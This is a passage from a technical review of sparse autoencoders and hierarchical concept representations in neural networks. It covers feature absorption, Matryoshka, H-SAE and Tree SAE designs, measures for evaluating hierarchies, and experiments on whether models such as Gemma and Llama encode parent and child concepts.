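A network may also represent a single concept with more than one direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for month names form a ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, moved activations around this ring and found that the model's predictions about months changed accordingly. The ring as a whole therefore affects the model's predictions, but each feature of a standard autoencoder has only one direction.

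Suppose a ring of radius 1 lies in a plane and the autoencoder may use only one feature for each point. A feature can reproduce points in its own direction exactly, and points on either side with an error that grows with the angle. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 features spaced around the ring, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. If two features may be active at once, four features, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, are enough to reproduce every point exactly.

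Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature has D dimensions and the autoencoder may use at most k < D directions for it at once, the number of directions needed for a maximum error ε is at least proportional to

(t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

where t is the distance of the points from the origin. The result assumes that the points fill at least a small patch of directions in those D dimensions, so that no simpler description would do. With one active direction, halving the error doubles this lower bound for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one.

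With a sparsity penalty, features can still split even when more of them are allowed to be active. A point on the ring halfway between two axes has coordinates of about 0.71 and 0.71, so describing it with the axes gives a penalty of 1.41λ. An extra feature pointing directly at it reduces the penalty to λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when the points fill a whole sphere and the penalty is not too large, adding such a feature lowers the average loss even though the axes already span the space. Their proof covers only this penalty, not TopK.

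In one analysis of Mistral-7B, 12 features of a standard sparse autoencoder contributed most to the representation of months. With a dictionary of subspaces, one of several proposed remedies, two groups of directions contributed most. The split into month features doesn't require a hierarchy, since a feature for January can be a short arc of the ring of months rather than a separate concept below "month".

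### What splitting reveals about the network

Splitting cannot show whether a network represents a parent concept separately. Two networks could have the same activations for the ten dogs but use them differently in later layers. The first might use the direction d to predict barking for every breed, while the second responds only to the complete patterns d + l and d + p. An autoencoder trained on these activations has no access to the later layers, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. The lack of a general dog feature is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs, nor does a labrador feature show that it handles labradors separately.

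Splitting does not show that the narrower features form a hierarchy, because independent colours and shapes or a ring of months can also produce it. The geometry of the activations also limits which categories features can separate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each concept by the set of inputs it applies to. A feature with a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate labradors from other dogs only if such a boundary lies between the two sets.

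If the activations for other dogs surround those for labradors on several sides, separating them takes several features, each active only on labradors. Even this fails if activations for other dogs lie between those for labradors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not always work for hierarchical concepts. A narrow feature may be active on an irregular set of inputs even if the concept is clearly defined.

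Splitting provides some evidence about the activations. When a new feature reduces the reconstruction error, as many did in the experiments by Leask and colleagues, it captures variation that the smaller dictionary missed. That variation may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of their model's weight matrices and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. It still found many features for single words, so these can appear without the network's training. The other features made little sense, so that training had evidently added structure.

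Researchers can test whether the network uses a particular distinction by changing the activations and seeing how its later computation responds. The experiment with "short" did this for the first letter and found one general direction, although the autoencoder's feature for that letter missed some words. The experiment with months found a ring that the autoencoder had divided into separate features. In both cases the network's representation was simpler than the autoencoder's list of features suggested.

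## Can a sparse autoencoder be built to learn a hierarchy?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder lowers its sparsity penalty when a dog feature stops firing on labradors, so it tends to lose parent features as its dictionary grows. Since 2025, researchers have tried to keep these features by changing the loss, the encoder or the layout of the dictionary. Most of the new designs reduce absorption with only slightly worse reconstruction. It is harder to show that their parents and children form a meaningful hierarchy.

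### Losses that protect general features

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several dictionaries, each inside the next like a set of Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order. They require the first m₁ features to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary size D. The loss adds up the errors:

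‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(D)‖²

Here ĥ(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features. A dog feature near the front of the list has to fire on labradors, because the smaller dictionaries have no labrador feature to take its place.

The ten dogs from the earlier example (five labradors with activation d + l and five poodles with d + p) show what this loss favours. Suppose there are three features, at most two of them active at once, and the first must also reconstruct the dogs on its own. The table compares three choices for the first feature. In each case, the other two features can reduce the full dictionary's error to zero.

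| Direction of the first feature, before scaling | Squared error of the first feature alone |
|---|---|
| d | 10 |
| d + l | 7.5 |
| d + ½l + ½p | 5 |

The broad feature in the last row has the lowest error and fires on all ten dogs, so the autoencoder keeps a parent feature. But its direction includes part of both breeds' directions, and the other two features must point along l − p and p − l to correct for this. With ten equally common breeds, it would include only a tenth of each breed's direction. The loss therefore preserves the set of inputs on which a parent fires better than the parent's direction.

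Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka design on synthetic data with a known tree of features. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the parent feature stopped firing when one of its children fired. In the Matryoshka version, it kept firing, and the learned directions matched the true ones with only small errors.

Consistency regularisation leaves the features unordered and adds a penalty instead. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, pair each feature i with the feature j whose direction is most similar to it, and add a term for each pair:

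ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared activations over a batch of tokens. For the ten dogs, a dictionary with the perpendicular directions d, l and p has no penalty, because every ρ is zero. If the labrador feature has absorbed the dog direction, its cosine similarity with the dog feature is 0.71, and the pair's term is 0.5 × (√5 + √10) ≈ 2.7.

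The batch norms alone don't completely prevent absorption. By Jin and colleagues' formula, the sum of the norms is smallest when the child has taken over a small share of the parent, about 10% for the median pair in their tests. The penalty may also push apart features whose directions overlap in the network, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could suppress distinct features of this kind.

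They compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and about 100 active at a time. The prediction score in the table is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as deleting the activations. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Autoencoder | Absorption | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
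| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 |
| BatchTopK with consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.9628 |

The consistency penalty removes about two-thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction, while the Matryoshka loss removes more but worsens reconstruction slightly. Strengthening the penalty narrows the gap but noticeably lowers the prediction score. In a separate test, doubling it reduced absorption from 5.9% to 4.3% and the prediction score from 0.9629 to 0.9521. Jin and colleagues write that their method also had the lowest absorption on two larger models, but they report 4.1% for it on Llama 3 8B, against 3.5% for Matryoshka.

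Neither loss produces a list of parents and children. Anyone who wants a hierarchy has to look for it among the finished features.

### Choosing features in sequence

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all feature activations in one step, whereas this design uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding. It starts with the whole activation as the residual (the part still to be explained) and repeats three steps:

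1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Use that dot product as the feature's activation.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual.

The new residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the next feature has to explain a different part of the activation. This suits a hierarchy in which parents and children are perpendicular but siblings may overlap, a pattern the paper calls conditional orthogonality. If the activation is 2d + l and the dictionary contains both d (dog) and l (labrador), the algorithm chooses d first and l second.

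However, the sequence does not prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature pointing along 2d + l. Its dot product with the activation is √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2 for the dog feature, so the algorithm selects it first and leaves no residual.

The experimental results are mixed too. On synthetic trees, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that only matching pursuit, and not a Matryoshka autoencoder, preserved the relations both within and between levels. But on activations from GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary TopK autoencoder, although matching pursuit reconstructed those activations better than any other design compared.

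### Gates between parents and children

Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In H-SAE, by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each top-level feature has its own small dictionary, called an expert. When a parent is among the k most active features, its expert receives a compressed version of the activation and can switch on one child. The reconstruction is then

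ĥ = sum over the active parents j of (zⱼvⱼ + the contribution of the child from expert j)

A labrador feature in the dog expert can fire only when the dog feature fires. The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error from using the parent features alone, which discourages parents that only switch on experts.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAE on a billion activations of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAE reconstructed the activations better than a TopK autoencoder and showed less absorption. Its features for translations of the same sentence were also more alike. Between the eight strongest features for an English sentence and the eight strongest for its French translation, an average of 8.4 features appeared on only one list, compared with 9.8 for TopK.

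H-SAE may reconstruct activations better partly because it uses more active features. Each of its 32 active parents can add a child, for a total of up to 64 features, while the TopK autoencoder used 32. In a later test on three image models, both used 64 features, and H-SAE reconstructed the activations slightly worse than TopK in one model and clearly worse in the other two.

*Tree SAE* allows more levels and learns which parent each feature should have. It arranges the features in layers and assigns each one at most one parent, from an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the model sets the child's activation to zero. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the features up to each layer must together reconstruct the input activation without the later layers. During training, the algorithm moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with large accumulated errors.

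Such a gate guarantees that parent and child fire together, but not that their meanings are related. One feature in *Tree SAE* responded to expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning". It also fired weakly on political words, so a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed the usual test for being its child. Another feature had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many others.

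*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second test. It trains a linear probe for the child's concept and requires both the parent's and the child's directions to be among the five closest to the probe's. By this standard, its trees contained substantially more valid parent-child pairs than researchers could find in already trained TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit autoencoders. On GPT-2 small, it had about as little absorption as Matryoshka and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK. However, many features never fire because of the rigid structure, and some pairs in the tree still fail the second test.

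### What a hierarchy should satisfy

Researchers had mostly judged these hierarchies by selected examples or their own measures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) proposes a common set of seven requirements, with a way to measure each without human labels, and applies these measures to images.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are to one another |
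| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of pairs in which the parent's images are more varied than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the typical images of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
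| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on images where a child is active |

The last four depend on how features behave on individual images. An invented example with one parent and one child shows how they differ.

| Image | Tennis | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

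The racket feature is active on four images and the tennis feature on three of those, so activation implication is 0.75. The tennis feature is at least as strong as the racket feature on two of these three, so dominance is 0.67. The tennis feature is active on four images in all, and the racket feature is also active on three of them, so refinement is 0.75. The conditional correlation is −1 because the tennis feature weakens each time the racket feature gets stronger. On image 4 the tennis feature disappears, which is the familiar form of absorption. Grandien and colleagues call the gradual weakening soft absorption.

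A parent does not have to be stronger than its child on every image. For example, a photograph may clearly show a racket when it is uncertain whether the sport is tennis or squash. Grandien and colleagues therefore interpret dominance and correlation as averages over many images. They also checked the structural measures against ImageNet's human-built hierarchy of categories. In 94% of its parent-child pairs, the parent's images were more varied than the child's, as the abstractness measure requires.

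### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that handles both images and text. Four were TopK, matching pursuit, H-SAE and the Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides the features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth is a second Matryoshka design, which nests levels of sparsity. It reconstructs each activation from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144.

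Every autoencoder had about 6,144 features, and in the tests Grandien and colleagues kept the 64 strongest for each input. H-SAE comes with a hierarchy, but for the others they built a graph by linking one feature to another if the first was active for at least 90% of the second's total activation. They then removed small fragments, features with too many children, and links already implied by a longer path. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. The table gives averages over three training runs.

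| Autoencoder | Features in graph, CLIP | At third level or below, CLIP | Unexplained variance, CLIP | Unexplained variance, DINOv2 | Unexplained variance, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 13.6% | 30.4% | 18.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
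| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels. Matching pursuit reconstructs best but has no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because after it subtracts a feature's contribution, activating a similar feature adds little. The plain TopK autoencoder, though not designed to be hierarchical, has sensible parents and groups of similar siblings. Its activations fit the hierarchy less well, since children seldom activate with their parents and the activation strengths of parent and child are largely inconsistent.

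Only nested sparsity produced many features at a third level or deeper. For example, one of its features responds to birds and has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. However, about 1,700 of its features on CLIP fire together with a sibling on more than half of the images where either fires, so some of the apparent depth may consist of near-duplicates. The nested-dictionary design learned mostly abstract features, and its parents were barely more general than its children.

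H-SAE's parents and children fire together by design, but Grandien and colleagues conclude that its hierarchy lacks meaning. The children were almost never more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated one of its children had no recognisable subject in common. Muchane and colleagues had found meaningful children in text, such as "divorce" and "engagement" under "marriage". The results could differ because one study used images and the other used text. However, Muchane and colleagues displayed cases in which the child fired strongly, and such examples do not show how common meaningful children are.

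Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a hierarchy. The average conditional correlation was positive, but each design had many parents that weakened as their children got stronger. The two Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption more than they reduced this gradual form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that allowing more active features might help, even if the result is less sparse.

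### Why theory and experiment seem to disagree

The TopK result appears to conflict with Dorrell's theorem that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that fires only when another does. About a third of the TopK autoencoder's features on CLIP belong to a parent-child graph, but Dorrell found no strict pairs among millions in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small.

The two results define a pair differently. Suppose a child feature has an activation of 1 on 200 of the 500,000 images, and its parent is active on 180 of those 200. The parent covers 90% of the child's activation, so the graph includes the link. But even one strong activation without the parent can satisfy Dorrell's condition, and this child has 20 of them. The pair therefore counts as a hierarchy in the graph without violating the theorem. Raising the graph's threshold to very high values makes it noticeably smaller, as expected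 if many of its links have exceptions.

TopK also lacks the penalty that Dorrell's proof relies on, which falls with every small transfer of activation from parent to child. Transferring a tenth of the dog feature's activation to the labrador feature leaves both active, so there is no benefit until the dog feature becomes weak enough to drop out of the top 64 and free a place for another feature. Jin and colleagues prove that TopK still favours complete absorption over a parent and child that are both active, but it lacks the incentive at every step that makes strict pairs unstable under Dorrell's objective.

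Soft absorption also fits both results. If a parent fires more weakly when its child fires, but still fires, it keeps its place in the graph while the child takes over part of its role. The graph therefore shows that near-hierarchies are common in this TopK autoencoder, but not that strict ones are. A direct comparison would require applying both tests to the same dictionary.

### Trees and graphs

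A tree gives each child one parent, so it cannot represent a feature that belongs to two overlapping categories. Topic models had the same problem with sports injuries. The graphs for CLIP contain many such cases. The TopK graph has 3,011 links, and about 160 of its 2,120 features have no parent, so the others average about 1.5 parents each. Turning it into a tree would require deleting about a third of the links.

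Some of these links may be accidental, however. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, try to separate real parents from features that merely occur with the child. Their adaptive graph autoencoder evaluates whole sets of parents instead of single links. A set has to meet three conditions:

1. All the parents are active on most tokens where the child is active.
2. The sum of the parents' contributions resembles the child's contribution more closely than smaller or alternative sets do.
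3. Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction, so that it is more than a redundant copy.

A feature may end up with no parent, one or several. Training then alternates between finding the graph and using it to improve the features. One of these improvements reverses absorption. If a labrador feature points along d + l, the algorithm leaves it the part along l and adds the part along d to the dog feature's activation:

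z(d + l) = zd + zl

This is the exchange from Dorrell's proof in reverse, so it leaves the reconstruction unchanged but would raise a standard sparsity penalty.

In a synthetic test with 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two, the method found every parent set correctly. It also rejected all 32 false relations that Shen and colleagues had prepared. *Tree SAE* identified the correct parent for only two of the eight single-parent features. An ordinary autoencoder recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data almost perfectly without representing how the features are related, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a method has found the right hierarchy.

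Shen and colleagues then trained the method on Gemma 2 2B. Of about 30,700 active features, 65% had no parents or children, 12% had children but no parents, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. A tree allows each feature only one parent, so it would misrepresent that 5%, which is almost a quarter of the features that have parents. The method reconstructed about as well as the alternatives, explaining 67.0% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary autoencoder and 68.0% for Matryoshka. The Matryoshka design reconstructed best here, unlike in the test by Jin and colleagues, so its effect on reconstruction depends on the setting.

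Shen and colleagues found that 69.6% of the relations they sampled from their method passed three tests of reliability, compared with 40.6% of those from a graph built afterwards from an ordinary autoencoder. Two of the tests resemble the conditions the method uses to choose parents, which gives it an advantage. In the third, a language model judged whether each relation made sense, without information about which method had produced it. It accepted 77% of the relations for features with one parent and 75% for features with several, compared with 69% and 58% for the ordinary autoencoder. The method's lead is smaller on this test but still clear for features with several parents.

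One of these features responds to references to appellants in court cases. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to forms of the word "appeal", and to parties in litigation. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child was active, and the child was active on all but six of the tokens where all three parents were. It behaves almost like the combination of its parents, as the "blue square" feature did. A feature with several parents may therefore be a composed feature rather than a concept that belongs to several categories.

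### Does an imposed hierarchy describe the network?

On the same CLIP embeddings, the learned hierarchies ranged from none at all to one containing all 6,137 of H-SAE's features. Differences this large must come largely from the autoencoders. The designs also had similar relative strengths on all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attributed most of the difficulties to the training methods. When a design allows child features to fire only with their parents, the fact that they fire together is not evidence about the network.

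Comparing reconstruction quality cannot settle the question either. When Shen and colleagues applied their reversal of absorption once to a trained autoencoder, measured absorption fell from 42% to 28%, while explained variance changed by only 0.00004. Descriptions with more and less absorption therefore fit the same activations about equally well.

Recurrence across training runs would be better evidence, but only if the same features and links recur. Grandien and colleagues' graphs varied little in size across three runs, but this does not show that the runs found the same parents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that useful features recur across runs or levels of sparsity.

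Some links do seem to reflect what a network has learned, even when they don't form a sensible visual category. In the nested-sparsity autoencoder for CLIP, one parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These look different, but the word "pool" connects them in CLIP's training captions. The autoencoder worked only with the embeddings, so the similarity probably came from CLIP.

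Shen and colleagues also tested their features by removing the leading feature for each of the 26 first letters from Gemma 2 2B's activations. This reduced the model's score for the correct letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary autoencoder's features. Returning absorbed content to a general feature may therefore make that feature more useful for controlling the model's behaviour. But the experiment changed one feature at a time and did not test the links between parents and children. To test a link, researchers would have to change the parent's direction and measure whether the network's behaviour changes on the child's cases.

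## Do neural networks represent hierarchies themselves?

The trees that sparse autoencoders find depend heavily on the autoencoders' design, so researchers have also looked for hierarchies by studying how networks learn, measuring the angles between representations of concepts, and editing networks' activations.

### Broad distinctions come first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for how such a network learns. With two matrices, it predicts the properties of an item x as

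ŷ = W₂W₁x

The table below adds "grows" and "has roots" to the five properties in their smallest example.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes this table as a sum of modes. Each mode has a value for every item, a value for every property, and an overall strength s. If the network starts with weights close to zero, it learns each mode separately, in a time of about

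(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ε is the mode's strength at the start and τ sets the unit of time. The last column below uses ε = 0.001 and τ = 1.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Properties involved | Strength | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | + | + | + | + | All seven | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals or plants | + | + | − | − | All except "grows" | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | Flies, swims | 1 | 6.9 |
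| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | Bark, petals | 1 | 6.9 |

Broad distinctions are stronger because more items and properties contribute to them, so the deep network learns them first. A network with a single weight matrix would take between 6.9 and 7.9 units of time to learn each mode, so it would learn them all almost together. The deep network's prediction that salmon fly also wrongly rises to about 0.38 while the network can tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, before falling to 0.

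Both supports and scopes are nested here. The bird-or-fish mode is active on two of the four items that the animals-or-plants mode covers, and involves two of its six properties. This nesting is in the data table, but the network's hidden layer may contain any rotation of the modes, as in factor analysis, so no single unit has to represent animals. The last two modes also have equal strength, so two mixtures of them, each covering all four items, would describe the table equally well.

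There is less evidence about the order in which language models learn. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that they learn broader semantic categories faster, and proposes that they separate verbs from other words before they separate tenses. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked 35 categories of words in the output weights of Pythia-160M, a small model with public checkpoints throughout training. All 35 became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000. Of these, 19 became decodable at the same checkpoint, so the checkpoints can't show any order among them.

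### A taxonomy of invented words

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, put their own hierarchy into the training data. They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a binary tree with three levels of branching, and gave each group in the tree its own shared properties. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens and never described the tree.

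One entity also had a property that the text never mentioned for its closest sibling. After training, the models gave the sibling a higher probability of having this property than of having similar properties that belonged to entities in other groups. The difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, so those properties must have caused it.

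Clustering the activations for the entities' names recovered the entire invented tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. Clustering produces a tree from any data, but the trees it produced before this training did not match the invented one.

The effect depended on the network as well as the data. It was stronger in models that had already trained on more ordinary text and weaker in larger models. The larger Pythia models also memorised the invented facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that grouping the entities was less necessary for them.

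Latents with nested supports would produce nested clusters like these, but the experiment does not identify a latent that is active on each group. The network could also generalize a property directly from one entity to a similar one, without representing their common parent.

### Directions for general and specific concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model to look for the parent itself. This step gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The network computes the vector λ from the preceding text, while γ(y), the word's unembedding, is fixed after training. One concept is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, as the mammal words are a subset of the animal words.

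A vector ℓ represents "animal" if adding it to λ makes animal words more probable without changing the odds between one animal and another, or affecting unrelated concepts. This definition has two consequences:

1. Every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ(animal). Otherwise, adding the vector would favour some animals over others.
2. ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal), the refinement that turns "animal" into "mammal". Otherwise, adding the animal vector would change the odds between mammals and other animals.

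The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The design of H-SAE builds on this geometry.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. We can stretch the space of unembeddings and adjust λ to compensate, which changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues whiten the unembeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the predicted right angles do not appear, so the pattern depends partly on the method.

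They tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% had nearly the predicted dot product with the vector, while random words had a dot product near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words had a dot product near 0 too. The cosine similarity between a parent's vector and the refinement leading to its child was close to 0, as predicted. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

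They also measured how adding a broad contrast to λ changes the log odds. The table gives the average change, with standard deviations for the finer contrast.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Finer contrast | Change in finer contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

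The finer contrasts barely change on average, but the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22 in log odds, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of three or more. The intervention is also limited because, for any text, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings. It therefore measures the same geometry again and does not test how the network processes a sentence about mammals.

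These sets of words are supports if words are the rows of a table, and scopes if each word's score is an observed variable. They count as scopes because adding a concept's vector raises the scores of exactly the words in its set. The nesting comes from WordNet in both cases, so the experiment shows that the sets have directions in the network but does not show that the network arranged them in a hierarchy.

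### Do made-up concepts pass the same test?

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that these results are nearly inevitable. Its plots look much the same for nonsense categories and for random, untrained unembeddings. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening brings the unembeddings even closer to perpendicular.

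Its main example has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

blegg · lant = 1/3
blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

The blegg vector is therefore perpendicular to lant − blegg, even though the categories are meaningless. The article uses sums instead of averages, so the equality doesn't hold there, but averages have the scaling that Park and colleagues require. Gemma's 256,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 2,048 dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately in a real model.

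An earlier version of the criticism, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language*, claimed that even joy and sadness, which are opposites, come out perpendicular. One of Park's team replied in the comments that the plot did not include an estimate of the vector for joy. With that estimate, the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two emotions was 0.68, far from perpendicular.

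As one control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine was far from 0. This control is weak because even meaningless vectors would produce this result. For example, if p and c are perpendicular and have the same length, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71.

A better control used a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so some of the child's words were missing from its parent's sample. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine then fell to about −0.2, close to the −0.24 expected for perpendicular word vectors and a parent with twice as many words as its child. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed near 0. The remaining words could substitute for the missing ones, presumably because words in a category share a direction. This control shows that the geometry also reflects meaning, although the critics are right that perpendicular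 vectors are weak evidence on their own.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Representing real semantic structure may still not require a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. On average, this tendency declines roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words in the hierarchy.

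They prove that, in a balanced binary tree where co-occurrence depends only on this distance, broad contrasts between branches account for at least as much variation as finer ones. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve gives the contrast between plants and animals a strength of about 2.7, and the contrasts between birds and fish and between flowers and trees a strength of 1.8 each. This is the same order as in the deep linear network, but it comes from word counts instead of lists of properties.

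The pattern appeared in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a much simpler model that derives word vectors from co-occurrence. Vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone also approximately passed Park and colleagues' test for perpendicular refinements. The geometry can therefore arise without a mechanism specific to hierarchies, although a network might still use it. Nava and Wyart do not extend their theory to how transformers learn or use context.

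### Neurons for dogs and for animals

Individual neurons provide more direct evidence of nested supports. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as an expert on a concept if its activation separates sentences about that concept from other sentences well enough. In Pythia 12B, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal", compared with 0.6% and 8% in two baselines. Across ten domains, this share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports.

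Some neurons respond both to sentences about particular animals and to sentences about animals in general, as a parent feature should. However, more than half of the neurons common to the four animals did not qualify as experts on "animal". The comparison also does not show whether later layers use these neurons to treat a dog as an animal.

### Changing a concept's parent

Editing activations can test what a network uses. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Tokyo is part of". They estimated a linear map from the activation at "Tokyo" in one layer to the activation at "Japan" in a later layer. Inverting the map gave a direction for "part of Japan" in the activations of places. They did the same for people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested the maps on held-out branches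 of each hierarchy.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-matching direction identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Replacing one parent's direction with another's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, however, the directions identified the correct parent 80% of the time, but the edits worked only 12% of the time. A linear map can therefore recover information from a network along directions that have little effect on its answers.

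The most informative experiment changed only a city's country, then asked the model separately for the city's country, region and continent. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected result.

| Edit to the country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region, such as Japan to China | Changes, 42% | Stays, 85% | Stays, 85% |
| Another region of the same continent | Changes, 32% | Changes, 55% | Stays, 85% |
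| Another continent, such as Japan to France | Changes, 30% | Changes, 56% | Changes, 63% |

If the three answers are the observed variables, this pattern fits nested scopes. A latent for the continent would affect all three answers, one for the region would affect the region and country answers, and one for the country would affect only the country answer. However, any system that gave consistent answers about geography would produce the same pattern, even if it stored every fact separately.

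The bottom row also makes it unlikely that the model derives the continent from the country, because the continent changed more than twice as often. If both figures cover the same cities, the continent changed without the country in at least a third of cases. One explanation is that the direction for France includes a component for Europe, much as a child's vector includes its parent's in Park and colleagues' geometry. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change passes through each level in turn.

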